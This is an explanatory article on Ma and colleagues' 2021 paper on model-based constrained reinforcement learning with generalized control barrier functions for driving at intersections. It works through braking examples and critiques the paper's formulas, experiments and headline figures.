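# Haitong Ma's model-based constrained reinforcement learning with generalized control barrier functions

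## What problem was the paper written to solve?

*Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function* is a robotics paper by Haitong Ma, Jianyu Chen, Shengbo Eben Li and four coauthors, all of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Ma and colleagues (2021) posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 2 March 2021 and published it that autumn at IROS, a large robotics conference. The conference's official venue was Prague, but it met online because of the pandemic, according to the organiser Guarant's event page, *2021 IEEE/RSJ International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS 2021)*. Ma was then a master's student, advised by Li and another coauthor, Sifa Zheng.

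The paper presents a way to train a driving policy under safety constraints. During training, a model of the vehicles predicts a few steps ahead, and a constraint limits how fast the policy may approach the boundary between safe and unsafe states. The researchers specified this model by hand, so training adjusts only the policy and the value function.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each time step the system is in a state s, such as the positions and speeds of the cars at an intersection. A policy π maps the state to an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. Each step brings a reward, a number the designer defines so that good driving scores high. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below one, and J(π) is the average return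 of policy π. The value function gives the expected return from a particular state onward. Usually one neural network, the actor, represents the policy, and another, the critic, estimates the value function.

A designer could handle safety by subtracting points for collisions, but would then have to decide how many seconds of progress a collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart. Alongside the reward there is a cost, and J_C(π) is the expected discounted total of that cost. In the standard form, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) use in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the task is to

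maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer sets. (Ma and colleagues print "argmin" in their version of the formula, although their text speaks of maximizing reward.)

The constraint limits the average cost. Suppose each collision has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting. A policy that collides once in a hundred drives then has an expected cost of 0.01, which satisfies a limit of 0.02. If costs are never negative, only a limit of zero rules out every violation.

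A model-free algorithm has no description of how actions change states, so it must learn to meet the limit from recorded experience. With the usual cost signal, which is one for a violation and zero otherwise, every recorded cost is zero until the first violation, so the data can't show which manoeuvres lead towards a crash. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, make the general point that an algorithm without a model has to learn safety through interaction, and so may act unsafely early on. A graded cost that rises as the gap to the next car narrows would indicate danger sooner, but the algorithm would still have to try narrow gaps to observe the higher costs.

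Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the model-free method of Achiam and colleagues, limits constraint violations by keeping each policy update small. It guarantees only that the constraint is nearly satisfied, and the bound is loose. After an update, the expected cost may exceed the limit d by up to √(2δ)·ε·γ/(1−γ)², where δ caps the size of the update and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in the worst state. When γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900. Actual violations can be far smaller, but the bound does not rule out large ones.

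A model is a rule, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), that gives the next state from the present state and action. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted states. The algorithm can find a collision in the rollout and correct the policy before any car attempts the manoeuvre. Cheng and colleagues start from a rough model and estimate the missing part from data during training. Ma and colleagues write down equations for the controlled car and the traffic around it and learn no dynamics, so more training will not correct errors in the equations.

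### Receding horizon control and infeasibility

Control engineers working with known models had already run into a difficulty in receding horizon control that also arises in policy training. In this method, also called model predictive control, a controller computes the best sequence of actions over a finite number of future steps, applies only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. A constraint function h defines safety. It is zero or negative when a state is safe and positive when it is not. For a car approaching an obstacle, h can be minus the remaining distance.

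Infeasibility means that no available action satisfies the constraints. It can arise without warning even when the model is perfect. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an emergency-braking task in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that Li co-wrote. A car heads for a stationary obstacle, and the controller tries to brake as little as possible. Time advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 10 m/s².

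Suppose a car starts at 20 m/s with 30.5 metres remaining, numbers chosen here for easy arithmetic, and its controller plans five steps ahead. Without braking, the car covers 10 metres in five steps, so as long as more than 10 metres remain, the optimal acceptable plan is to do nothing. But stopping from 20 m/s takes 21 metres in this model.

| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Can full braking still prevent a crash? | Does some five-step plan satisfy the constraints? |
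|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 30.5 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 22.5 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | no | yes |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | no | yes |
| 1.1 | 8.5 | no | no |

The controller keeps finding acceptable plans for half a second even though the crash is already certain. Then, at 8.5 metres, even full braking carries the car 9 metres within the five steps, so the controller can no longer find an acceptable plan.

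The feasible region is the set of states from which some policy can keep satisfying the constraints indefinitely. It is usually smaller than the set of states that are safe now. A car 20.5 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s is safe now because it has hit nothing, but it is outside the feasible region. In the braking task, a car at speed v must be roughly v²/20 metres from the obstacle to be feasible, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance required.

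Few systems are as simple as the braking car. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (Dokania and Nakka, 2026) still describes exact computation of the largest such region as generally intractable. One exact method divides the state space into a grid, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The braking car has two state variables, so a grid with ten values per variable has a hundred cells. The driving task of Ma and colleagues has 41 state variables and would need 10⁴¹ cells.

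In reinforcement learning, a policy trained against a constraint on the next five predicted steps can likewise fail to account for danger beyond them. Yang and colleagues distinguish infeasibility caused by a badly designed constraint from infeasibility caused by a policy that is not yet fully trained. In their braking task, a policy after 50 training steps ran into states where it could no longer meet its constraint, but after 10,000 steps the problem had largely gone. More training does not help in the same way when the constraint covers too few steps. Because an algorithm like CPO changes the policy only a little at a time, it can also reach a point where no permitted update satisfies the constraints.

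### Pointwise constraints over a longer horizon

The usual remedy is to look further ahead. The designer imposes a pointwise constraint, which requires h to be at most zero at each predicted step, and lengthens the rollout until it covers the danger. The car above would need about 20 steps, because it takes that long to stop. Yang and colleagues tested this in their own braking task. With short horizons, some cars crashed from states in which full braking would have saved them. With ten steps, the controller could keep the car safe from nearly every state in the feasible region.

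Ma, Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (February 2021), a control paper that the reinforcement learning work built on. They tested adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another at a safe distance. Pointwise constraints over ten 0.1-second steps led to violations, but constraints over 50 steps did not.

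Longer horizons take more computation. With one standard solver, the controller in the cruise-control task needed 53.5 milliseconds per step with 50 pointwise constraints and 45.8 with a single constraint designed for the paper. Both versions optimized over 50 steps, so this useful but modest saving of about 14% came from having fewer constraints. A longer horizon also adds computation to policy training, because the algorithm has to compute a full rollout for the sampled states at every policy update.

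Prediction error is arguably the more serious problem. In the cruise-control task, the controller assumed that the car in front would hold its current acceleration over the whole five-second horizon. The constraint that limited the controller's choice was often around the 40th step, four seconds ahead, where the assumption mostly failed. By a rough calculation, an error of 1 m/s² in the assumed acceleration puts the predicted position off by 2 centimetres after 0.2 seconds and by 8 metres after four. A controller with a long horizon may therefore brake unnecessarily or miss a real danger.

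Another option is to keep the horizon moderate and require the last predicted state to lie in a set from which a safe continuation is known to exist. Dokania and Nakka do this, and in simulations of a simple wheeled vehicle they cut the number of infeasible points by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. However, this approach requires constructing the safe set first.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) offers a way to act early without predicting far. Instead of asking only whether the car will be safe, the designer limits how much of the remaining safety margin it may use up in one step. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, developed the version for discrete time steps and applied it to a two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles. In the notation of Ma and colleagues the condition is

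h(sₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − α)h(sₜ),

where α, the conservativeness coefficient, lies between zero and one. (Many authors reverse the sign and treat positive h as safe, which turns the inequality round.)

Suppose h is −10, a margin of ten metres, and α is 0.3. The next value of h may be at most −7, so the car may use up three metres of margin. It may then go to −4.9, and then to about −3.4. The permitted approach slows as the car nears the boundary, and the margin never quite reaches zero. With α = 0.1, the first step may use up only one metre. A larger α is more permissive. At α = 1 the right-hand side is zero, which leaves the pointwise constraint on the next step, h(sₜ₊₁) ≤ 0, and the car may use up its whole margin at once.

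A system that starts safe stays safe if every safe state has an action that satisfies the condition and the controller always picks one. But such an action may not exist. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, describe the choice of coefficient as a trade-off. A small value makes the system more cautious, but it may demand more than the brakes can deliver and so leave no action that satisfies the condition. A large value may never restrict the controller. There is still no general method for choosing the coefficient, and Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, call the choice challenging and dependent on the problem.

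Zeng and colleagues impose the barrier condition at every step of a prediction horizon. Ma and colleagues wanted to impose it only once, which would remove most of the rollout. But the ordinary condition compares neighbouring time steps, and in many driving problems an action takes more than one step to affect the constraint function. The relative degree, m, is the number of time steps before an action can affect the constraint function. In the braking task m is two, because the brake changes the speed during the first step and the changed speed alters the distance only in the second.

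When the relative degree is above one, the one-step condition cannot guide the choice of action. In the earlier example of the car at 20 m/s, with α set to 0.1, a current distance of 22.5 metres requires a next distance of at least 20.25 metres. The car will be at 20.5 metres whether it brakes or not, so both actions meet the condition. At 18.5 metres, the next distance must be at least 16.65 metres, but the car will be at 16.5 metres even under full braking, so no action meets it. The paper's generalized control barrier function addresses this case by comparing the constraint function's current value with its value m steps later.

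## How does the method work, and when does it guarantee safety?

The generalized control barrier function (GCBF) skips the time steps that an action cannot affect. For a constraint function h with relative degree m, it requires

h(sₜ₊ₘ) ≤ (1 − α)ᵐ h(sₜ).

Ma and colleagues introduced the condition in their February 2021 control paper, where they write λ for α. When m is 1, it is the ordinary barrier condition. Suppose instead that m is 3, α is 0.3 and the margin is 10 metres. The generalized condition then requires a margin of at least 0.7³ × 10 = 3.43 metres after three steps, the same minimum as applying the ordinary condition three times, but it does not constrain the two steps in between. A receding horizon controller imposes this one inequality each time it plans.

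### What the theorem assumes

The control paper includes a proof that the condition keeps a system safe. The proof links states m steps apart. With m = 2, the condition ties step 2 to step 0, step 4 to step 2 and so on, and a separate chain runs through the odd steps. If a chain starts at a safe state, h moves towards zero along it without becoming positive. The theorem therefore assumes that h is at most zero at every step from t+1 to t+m−1. An action taken at time t comes too late to change those values, so the assumption restricts where the system can start.

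The theorem also assumes an exact model, since a wrong prediction of sₜ₊ₘ would make the inequality meaningless. It further assumes that some policy can satisfy the condition at every state in the safe set, which is harder to achieve. With distance as the constraint function, for example, the braking car's safe set includes states from which it can no longer stop in time. Ma and colleagues concede in a remark that the invariant set this assumption requires "usually does not hold" in practice, and they defend the method by pointing to the larger feasible region they observed in cruise control.

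One way to restore the guarantee is to choose a better function than the distance. For their braking task, Yang and colleagues use B = −d + kv², where d is the distance and v the speed. The brake changes B within one step, so the ordinary condition works. With k = 0.05 and brakes of 10 m/s², the states where B is at most zero match the feasible region, while k = 0.5 excludes many states from which the car could stop. However, Yang and colleagues chose α = 0.1 from experience and did not check that the brakes could always satisfy the condition. This approach also requires deriving B from the physics, which is easy for one braking car but hard for a busy intersection. The GCBF needs only the distance, but it does not provide the guarantee.

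### The braking example in numbers

The control paper sets out a braking model but does not work through the condition, so the figures below are calculated here from the definition. The time step T is 0.1 seconds and the brakes can deliver 5 m/s², as in that paper's cruise-control task. After one step the distance is d − Tv, whatever the driver does. After two steps it is d − 2Tv − T²a, where a is the acceleration, negative for braking. With h = −d and m = 2, the condition becomes

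a ≤ [d(1 − (1 − α)²) − 2Tv] / T².

Consider a car 20 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s. It needs about 10 metres to stop.

| α | Highest acceleration allowed at 20 m (m/s²) | Distance below which a car at a steady 10 m/s must brake (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −160 | 100.5 |
| 0.05 | −5 | 20.5 |
| 0.3 | no braking needed | 3.9 |

With α = 0.01, the condition requires braking at sixteen times the strength of gravity, so the constraint is infeasible even though the state is safe and the car has twice the distance it needs to stop. *Model Predictive Control for Safety-Critical Systems Using Taylor's Theorem with Lagrange Remainder* (2026) notes that, for a related family of conditions, a trajectory can likewise remain safe while violating the barrier inequality. With α = 0.3, the constraint has no effect until the car is 3.9 metres from the obstacle, by which time it cannot stop.

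At α = 0.05 the condition requires exactly the car's maximum braking, 5 m/s². One step later the car is at 19 metres and 9.5 m/s, and the condition requires only 4.75 m/s². Distance and speed keep shrinking by 5% per step, so the distance never reaches zero. But at 20.6 metres and 10 m/s, the condition allows the car to coast, and if it does, one step later at 19.6 metres it must brake at 8.9 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. The deceleration along the gradual approach is αv/T, so at 20 m/s the same α would require 10 m/s², twice the car's maximum.

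Dividing by T² also magnifies prediction errors. A two-step rollout accumulates little error, but an error of one centimetre in the predicted distance shifts the permitted acceleration by 1 m/s².

These values of α do not carry over directly to Ma and colleagues' tests, which used 0.01 for cruise control and a fixed 0.3 for the intersection, with different constraint functions. The driving task also has m = 3. Choosing α is difficult beyond the braking-car example, too. In *Robot Safe Planning In Dynamic Environments Based On Model Predictive Control*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2024) write that the GCBF of the control paper still leaves a trade-off between feasibility and safety. They add that constraining one step cannot in general guarantee safety, because the controller does not constrain the steps before it.

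Their remedy keeps the GCBF as a single hard constraint and adds ordinary barrier conditions at every predicted step as soft constraints, which the controller may violate at a penalty. If the solver still fails, the robot brakes to a stop. They ran 500 simulated cases with five pedestrians who ignored the robot. The table shows the share of cases that ended in a collision, for two robot models and two values of the coefficient in the ordinary barrier conditions.

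| Controller | Double integrator, 0.08 | Double integrator, 0.12 | Unicycle, 0.08 | Unicycle, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard barrier conditions at every step | 26.2% | 37.6% | 15.2% | 27.6% |
| Soft barrier conditions at every step | 4.8% | 36.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Soft conditions plus one hard GCBF | 0.4% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 9.8% |

Under the hard conditions, tightening the coefficient from 0.12 to 0.08 reduced collisions for the double integrator, a robot steered by its acceleration, but raised the average number of solver failures from 13.5 to 21.7. Adding the GCBF helped this robot a great deal but barely helped the unicycle. In the unicycle model, speed is an input, so the relative degree is one and the added constraint is an ordinary barrier condition. Lu and colleagues did not test a controller with the GCBF alone, so the experiment supports using it to supplement other constraints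 more than to replace them.

### How many steps to predict

Proposition 1 of the reinforcement learning paper states that the rollout must have at least m steps. The policy's weights influence future values of h only through the actions, and no action affects h in fewer than m steps. In a shorter rollout, the gradient of the constraint with respect to the weights is therefore zero, so training has no direction in which to improve safety.

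This proves that a rollout of fewer than m steps is useless, and Ma and colleagues present it as proof that their method needs the fewest possible steps per update. It doesn't establish that m steps are enough for safety or the best choice for learning. In the braking example, full braking changes the distance by only 5 centimetres over two steps, but by 2.25 metres over ten. The longer rollout gives the algorithm a much larger effect to learn from, but also more prediction error.

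The method depends on having the right relative degree, m, which is determined by both the car and how the model is discretized. The braking model assumes that the car travels at its old speed throughout each step, so m is two. If the designer adds the ½aT² term to the distance, braking affects the distance within the first step and m drops to one. The relative degree may also differ from state to state. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) addresses the continuous-time version of this problem. A safety filter corrects a controller's unsafe actions, but in states where the action has no immediate influence on the barrier function, the filter lets through any action within the input limits. The proposed remedy combines several barrier functions.

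For their driving task, Ma and colleagues list a relative degree of three without deriving it. If the true value were two in some states, an action could cause a violation at the second step, which the constraint does not cover.

*Enhanced safe control for arbitrary relative degree* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose first author is Qichao Ma, not Haitong Ma, addresses both the effect of discretization and the variation between states. Its generalized discrete-time barrier function adds a "safety predictive horizon" and does not need a constant relative degree. Under certain conditions, it guarantees safety for the discretized system. For the original continuous system, it guarantees only that the state stays within a bounded deviation from the safe set when the sampling period is short enough.

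Other work also looks past the delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) shows that a sufficiently long prediction horizon reduces the relative degree to one, much as the GCBF treats m short steps as a single long one. *TTCBF* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses a truncated Taylor expansion instead. It needs one tuning function for any relative degree, whereas older high-order methods need a chain of auxiliary functions, with more to tune as the relative degree rises. The GCBF likewise has only one coefficient to tune.

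### The vehicle models

The model used for the rollouts has two parts, both specified by hand rather than learned. For the controlled car, Ma and colleagues use a dynamic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one, and calculates how steering and acceleration change the car's motion.

In the simpler model used for surrounding vehicles, each one keeps its current speed and either holds its heading or turns along a circle. The circle's radius depends on the size of the intersection, and in the simulated one, which is 50 metres across, it is 20 metres for a right turn and 30 for a left. At 10 m/s, a vehicle turning right would change its heading by about 3 degrees in a tenth of a second. The traffic simulator, SUMO, tells the algorithm whether each vehicle intends to turn or go straight. On a public road the system would have to infer that intention,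 and the prediction would still be wrong if a driver braked or changed their mind. The authors acknowledge that neither model is perfect, so the theorem's assumption of an exact model does not hold in their experiment.

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most model-based methods of this kind rely on some prior knowledge of the dynamics. Their system learns the dynamics with a group of neural networks that predict a range of possible next states, and learns the barrier function from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. They derive an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, rather than a guarantee of never leaving it. The bound holds only if the real system satisfies the barrier condition on average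 at each step, so the method still needs an action that satisfies the condition, even with a learned model.

### One round of training

The training algorithm, GCBF-MBPO, takes as input a policy that already satisfies the constraints, though the paper does not explain how to obtain one. In each round the current policy generates a batch of trajectories. From the sampled states, the algorithm uses the models to predict m steps ahead and estimates the return as

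G = r(sₜ, aₜ) + γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + γᵐr(sₜ₊ₘ, aₜ₊ₘ) + γᵐ⁺¹V(sₜ₊ₘ₊₁).

With m = 3, G adds four predicted rewards to V, the critic's estimate of all later rewards. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between G and its own estimate. Using the critic keeps the rollout short without ignoring later rewards. The method has no such long-range estimate for safety, so only the barrier condition guards against a collision beyond step m.

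The actor's update has to improve the return and satisfy the barrier constraints at once. Even for a single action, optimization under a discrete-time barrier condition is generally nonconvex, as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) points out, which means that a solver can settle on a solution that is not the best. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the curved functions with straight-line approximations around the current weights θ. They look for the change Δθ that solves

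minimize gᵀΔθ subject to z + CᵀΔθ ≤ 0 and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

The paper's reward formula adds up penalties for driving errors, so the problem is to minimize the expected total, whose gradient is g. Each entry of z measures how much the current policy violates one barrier constraint, and C holds the gradients of those constraints. The last inequality defines a trust region. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's choice of actions, and δ limits how much that choice can change, because the approximations are reliable only close to the current policy.

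A neural network has many thousands of weights, but the algorithm can avoid searching over all of them. It assigns a multiplier to each constraint, μ for the trust region and ν for the barrier constraints (the paper writes λ for μ), and solves for the multipliers first. This is the dual problem. With one barrier constraint it has a formula for its solution, and with several it needs a numerical solver. The best update is then

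Δθ = −H⁻¹(g + Cν)/μ.

The preprint and the published paper both omit the minus sign from this formula. As printed, it would push the policy towards higher penalties and larger violations. The printed gradient for the critic also lacks a minus sign. These omissions are probably typos, since a program that followed the printed formulas would get worse with training, but anyone reimplementing the method has to correct them.

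Sometimes no update inside the trust region satisfies the constraints. For a single constraint with gradient c, this happens when the shortfall z exceeds √(2δcᵀH⁻¹c), the most that one permitted update can remove. The algorithm then takes a recovery step,

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − √(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b,

which ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces violation. The paper does not define b. Constrained policy optimization uses the same formula, with b as the gradient of its one cost constraint. The driving task has many constraints, for eight surrounding vehicles and the road edge, and the paper leaves open how the recovery step combines them.

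The theorem in the control paper does not cover a policy trained this way, because the theorem requires the barrier condition to hold at every state. In the appendix of the reinforcement learning paper, the constraint gradient is an average over sampled states, so ample margins in easy traffic could offset violations in difficult traffic. Ma and colleagues report that violations still happened and blame the approximate solution technique. They suggest that an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a growing penalty for violations, might help.

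### Adjusting α during training

The second version of the algorithm changes α as training proceeds. After each round it computes ξ, the average amount by which the predicted trajectories violate the barrier constraints. If ξ exceeds a tolerance, the rule is

α ← α + βξ,

where β is a learning rate. A larger α is more permissive, so the algorithm responds to violations by loosening the constraint.

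Ma and colleagues argue that a very conservative α leads to more recovery steps and may harm constraint satisfaction. This can happen when the constraint is stricter than safety requires. Suppose the margin is now 10 metres and the current policy would leave 6 metres three steps later. With α = 0.1, the constraint requires 7.29 metres, so the policy falls short by 1.29. If no permitted update can close that gap, the algorithm takes a recovery step, which does not aim to improve performance on the driving task. With α = 0.3, the constraint requires only 3.43 metres. The same policy satisfies it, and the algorithm can resume ordinary updates, which account for both reward and safety.

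Raising α reduces ξ partly because of how ξ is defined. It measures violations of the barrier condition, not collisions, so a higher α lowers it even if the policy stays the same. The experiments are needed to determine whether the cars also drive more safely.

The rule can only loosen the constraint. If α becomes too large and the policy starts to brake late, as in the braking example with α = 0.3, ξ may rise again, and the algorithm will respond by raising α further. At α = 1 the condition requires only that the state m steps ahead be safe. Above 1, with m = 3, the right-hand side turns positive. At α = 1.5 and a margin of 10 metres, for example, the condition would allow the car to end up 1.25 metres past the boundary. A cap below 1 would be a simple safeguard, but the paper states no upper cap. With the listed settings, α rises slowly. Training starts at α = 0.1 with β = 0.001 and a tolerance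 of 0.3, so the smallest adjustments would take about 3,000 rounds to bring α to 1, although larger violations would shorten that. The paper does not report the values α reached.

In *Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, Xiong, Zhai and colleagues (2023) designed an adaptive barrier function for controllers that also relaxes the barrier constraint to keep the problem solvable. Dzhumageldyev and colleagues go further and use reinforcement learning to set the counterpart of α. In one of their versions, a neural network outputs a separate value, always between zero and one, for each obstacle and each predicted step. They still assume known dynamics, and they let the controller violate the barrier condition at a penalty, because limited inputs may make the condition impossible to satisfy.

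In their test with one fixed and two moving obstacles, the untrained controller hit the first moving obstacle. After training, the network assigned that obstacle a lower value, which tightened the constraint, so the simulated vehicle slowed earlier and passed safely. The rule of Ma and colleagues cannot tighten the constraint where the danger is.

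## What did the driving experiments show?

Ma and colleagues first tested the GCBF without learning, in the simulated cruise-control task. Pointwise constraints over ten steps had led to violations in that task, but constraints over 50 steps had not. A single GCBF constraint with α = 0.01 also avoided violations. This α lets the car use up about 1% of its remaining margin per step, or roughly 10% per second.

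Ten steps give one second of warning, in which a car braking at 5 m/s² slows by only 5 m/s. The GCBF covers an even shorter time, but its small α forces the controller to slow the car as soon as the gap starts to close quickly, long before a collision is one second away.

The 14% reduction in computing time was measured with the Ipopt solver. The reduction was 20.14% with sequential quadratic programming and 23.21% with a third solver, Bonmin. With Ipopt, even the slower version took about half of the 0.1 seconds available between decisions, so real-time control was possible without the reduction.

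Ma and colleagues compared ten trajectories and described the feasible region under the GCBF as only slightly larger. Ten trajectories from one task are weak evidence for a method whose safety theorem seldom applies in practice. *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) reports a run with the same kind of one-step constraint in which the controller could no longer find an acceptable plan after about five seconds, because constraining a single step had not confined the system enough.

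### The simulated intersection

For the reinforcement learning paper, Ma and colleagues trained policies to cross a six-lane intersection in the traffic simulator SUMO. The car had to follow a reference path to its exit lane without hitting other vehicles or the road edge. Six of the 41 numbers in the state describe the car's position and motion, three describe its deviation from the path, and 32 describe the positions, speeds and headings of eight surrounding vehicles. When fewer than eight vehicles are relevant, the environment adds distant virtual vehicles to make up the number. The policy outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. The team released the code as *safe exp env*, an add-on to Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of test environments for constrained reinforcement learning.

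Two circles, one at the front and one at the rear, represent each car. Each circle on the controlled car must stay at least a set distance from every circle on the other vehicles, which makes four constraints per vehicle. With eight other vehicles and two constraints for the road edge, there are 34 constraints in all. The GCBF applies each one once, at the third predicted step, while a ten-step pointwise method applies each one ten times, for a total of 340.

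The reward consists of penalties for leaving the path, missing the target speed and steering or accelerating hard. A car one metre to the side of the path loses 0.8 points at each time step, as much as one driving 4 m/s too slowly or pointing about 9 degrees off course. The reward has no penalty for collisions, so only the constraints discourage them.

Ma and colleagues compared fixed-α and adaptive-α GCBF-MBPO with two baselines, the model-free method CPO and a method they call MBPO. The latter comes from *Deep adaptive dynamic programming for nonaffine nonlinear optimal control problem* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) and is unrelated to the better-known algorithm of that name. This baseline assumes known dynamics and imposes the constraints at every predicted step (ten in this experiment).

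Most of GCBF-MBPO's update rule comes from this baseline, including the linear approximations, the trust region and the dual problem. Duan and colleagues include the two minus signs that Ma and colleagues left out, which confirms that the omissions were typos.

When no permitted update satisfies the constraints, Duan and colleagues first try a slightly larger trust region. If that fails, they minimize a mixture of the driving objective and a weighted sum of the constraints, with extra weight on the violated ones. Ma and colleagues instead drop the driving objective in their recovery step. They do not say which rule their MBPO baseline followed, so the two model-based methods may have differed in more than the constraint.

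Each method could use up to 2 million interactions with the simulated environment. Ma and colleagues report the figures in the first two columns below, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Method | Average violation | Average return | Less violation than MBPO | Less violation than CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF-MBPO, adaptive α | 0.169 | −1.052 | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| GCBF-MBPO, fixed α | 0.374 | −0.769 | 24.1% | 42.1% |
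| MBPO | 0.493 | −0.785 | – | 23.7% |
| CPO | 0.646 | −0.735 | – | – |

The violation figure measures how far the cars intruded on the safe distance, so it is not a collision count. For each pair of circles that are too close, it adds the shortfall in squared distance. If the safe distance were 5 metres, circles 4.9 metres apart would add 0.99 and circles 4 metres apart would add 9. An average of 0.169 could therefore come from many slight intrusions or a few serious ones. The formula leaves out the road edge, and it does not specify whether the shortfalls over an episode are summed or averaged. (In Ma and colleagues' preprint the formula also has a wrong sign, which the published version corrects.)

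Under the printed reward, a car that drove 4 m/s below its target speed for ten time steps would lose 8 points, far more than any average return in the table. Either the cars hardly ever had to slow down, which would be odd at a busy intersection, or Ma and colleagues scaled the returns in a way they do not describe.

### The headline figures

The abstract claims "up to four times fewer constraint violations", and the text gives a reduction of 24.14% to 73.83%. The two ends of that range compare different pairs of methods. The 73.83% figure compares adaptive α with CPO, the weakest baseline on safety (0.169 against 0.646, a ratio of 3.8), while the 24.14% figure compares fixed α with MBPO (0.374 against 0.493).

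The comparison with MBPO is more informative about the barrier condition than the comparison with CPO, because MBPO also uses a model and CPO does not. CPO's violations also depend on the cost limit that the designer sets, and Ma and colleagues do not list this limit among their many training settings. A lenient limit would increase both violations and return, and CPO had the most violations and the best return.

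The fixed-α version did slightly better than MBPO on both measures, but the table doesn't report the spread of results or the number of runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably with the random numbers used in training, so a 24% difference might shrink or disappear if the experiment were repeated. The 66% reduction with adaptive α is less likely to be due to chance, but we can't estimate how much less likely without repeated runs.

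At the intersection, MBPO used a ten-step horizon, although ten steps had been too few in cruise control. Ma and colleagues did not test a longer horizon there, so the result shows an advantage only over a short-horizon version of the pointwise method. They also did not test α = 1, which would have kept the three-step rollout but required only that the third state be safe. That run would have separated the effect of the barrier condition from that of a shorter rollout.

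Adaptive α had the fewest violations but also the worst return. Its total penalty was 37% larger than with fixed α and 43% larger than CPO's. Ma and colleagues call the changes in return reasonable, and they may well be for a car that avoids intrusions. Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their pedestrian simulations. Adding the GCBF to the robot steered by its acceleration, with a coefficient of 0.10 in the soft conditions, cut collisions from 22.4% to 3.4% of cases but lengthened the average trip from 12.2 to 13.6 seconds.

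The experiments show less clearly that the adaptation itself made the cars safer. With the smallest possible adjustments, α would need about 670 rounds to climb from its starting value of 0.1 to the fixed version's 0.3, though larger violations would speed this up. The adaptive version may therefore have done better only because its constraint was stricter for much of training, which would also explain its lower return. A run with α fixed at 0.1 would have shown whether the adaptation itself helped.

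Ma and colleagues report that with fixed α, violations were unstable during training and lowest in the middle, while with adaptive α they stayed low throughout. The averages in the table probably describe late training, even though the text presents them as violations during training. Returns started below −20, so an average that included the early rounds would be unlikely to be near −1.

### Learning speed

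Ma and colleagues also report that their method learns 3.36 times faster than MBPO. They counted the interactions each method needed to reach average returns of −20, −10 and −5. Averaged over both GCBF versions, the count was about 30% of MBPO's. They do not give separate counts for each threshold, and they leave CPO out of the comparison, although they claim in the abstract that their method converges faster than "baseline constrained RL approaches" in general.

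All three thresholds are far below the final returns, which were between −0.7 and −1.1. The figure therefore measures how quickly a poor policy became passable, not how long the methods took to reach their final performance. Adaptive α ended with a lower return than MBPO.

The speedup is also very close to 10/3, the ratio between the ten-step and three-step rollouts. This may be a coincidence, but Ma and colleagues argue that long rollouts use up too much "sampling information". They do not explain which steps they counted as interactions, and if they included predicted steps, most of the speedup would come from the counting method. A predicted step takes only computing time, whereas a step in the environment requires driving experience, which is much more expensive to collect on a real road.

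### The real car

For the third experiment, the team ran a trained policy on an industrial computer inside a Changan CS55, a Chinese sport utility vehicle. Test regulations did not allow the six-lane layout, so the team used a two-lane intersection. The surrounding traffic existed only in a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real car. The twin received the car's position and motion, placed a copy of the car among virtual vehicles, and sent those vehicles' states back to the onboard computer.

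Ma and colleagues selected nine cases, three each for turning left, going straight and turning right. The car slowed down in six of them, left its reference path to steer around other vehicles in four, stopped and waited in two, and accelerated in one. Some cases combined several responses. For instance, when going straight, the car slowed down in all three cases, and also steered around other vehicles in two and stopped in the third. It responded differently in each of the three right turns.

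This variety matters because a policy could satisfy distance constraints by stopping whenever anything came near, but the trained policy evidently adapted its response to the situation. The test also used real steering, brakes and tyres, which the hand-written bicycle model only approximates.

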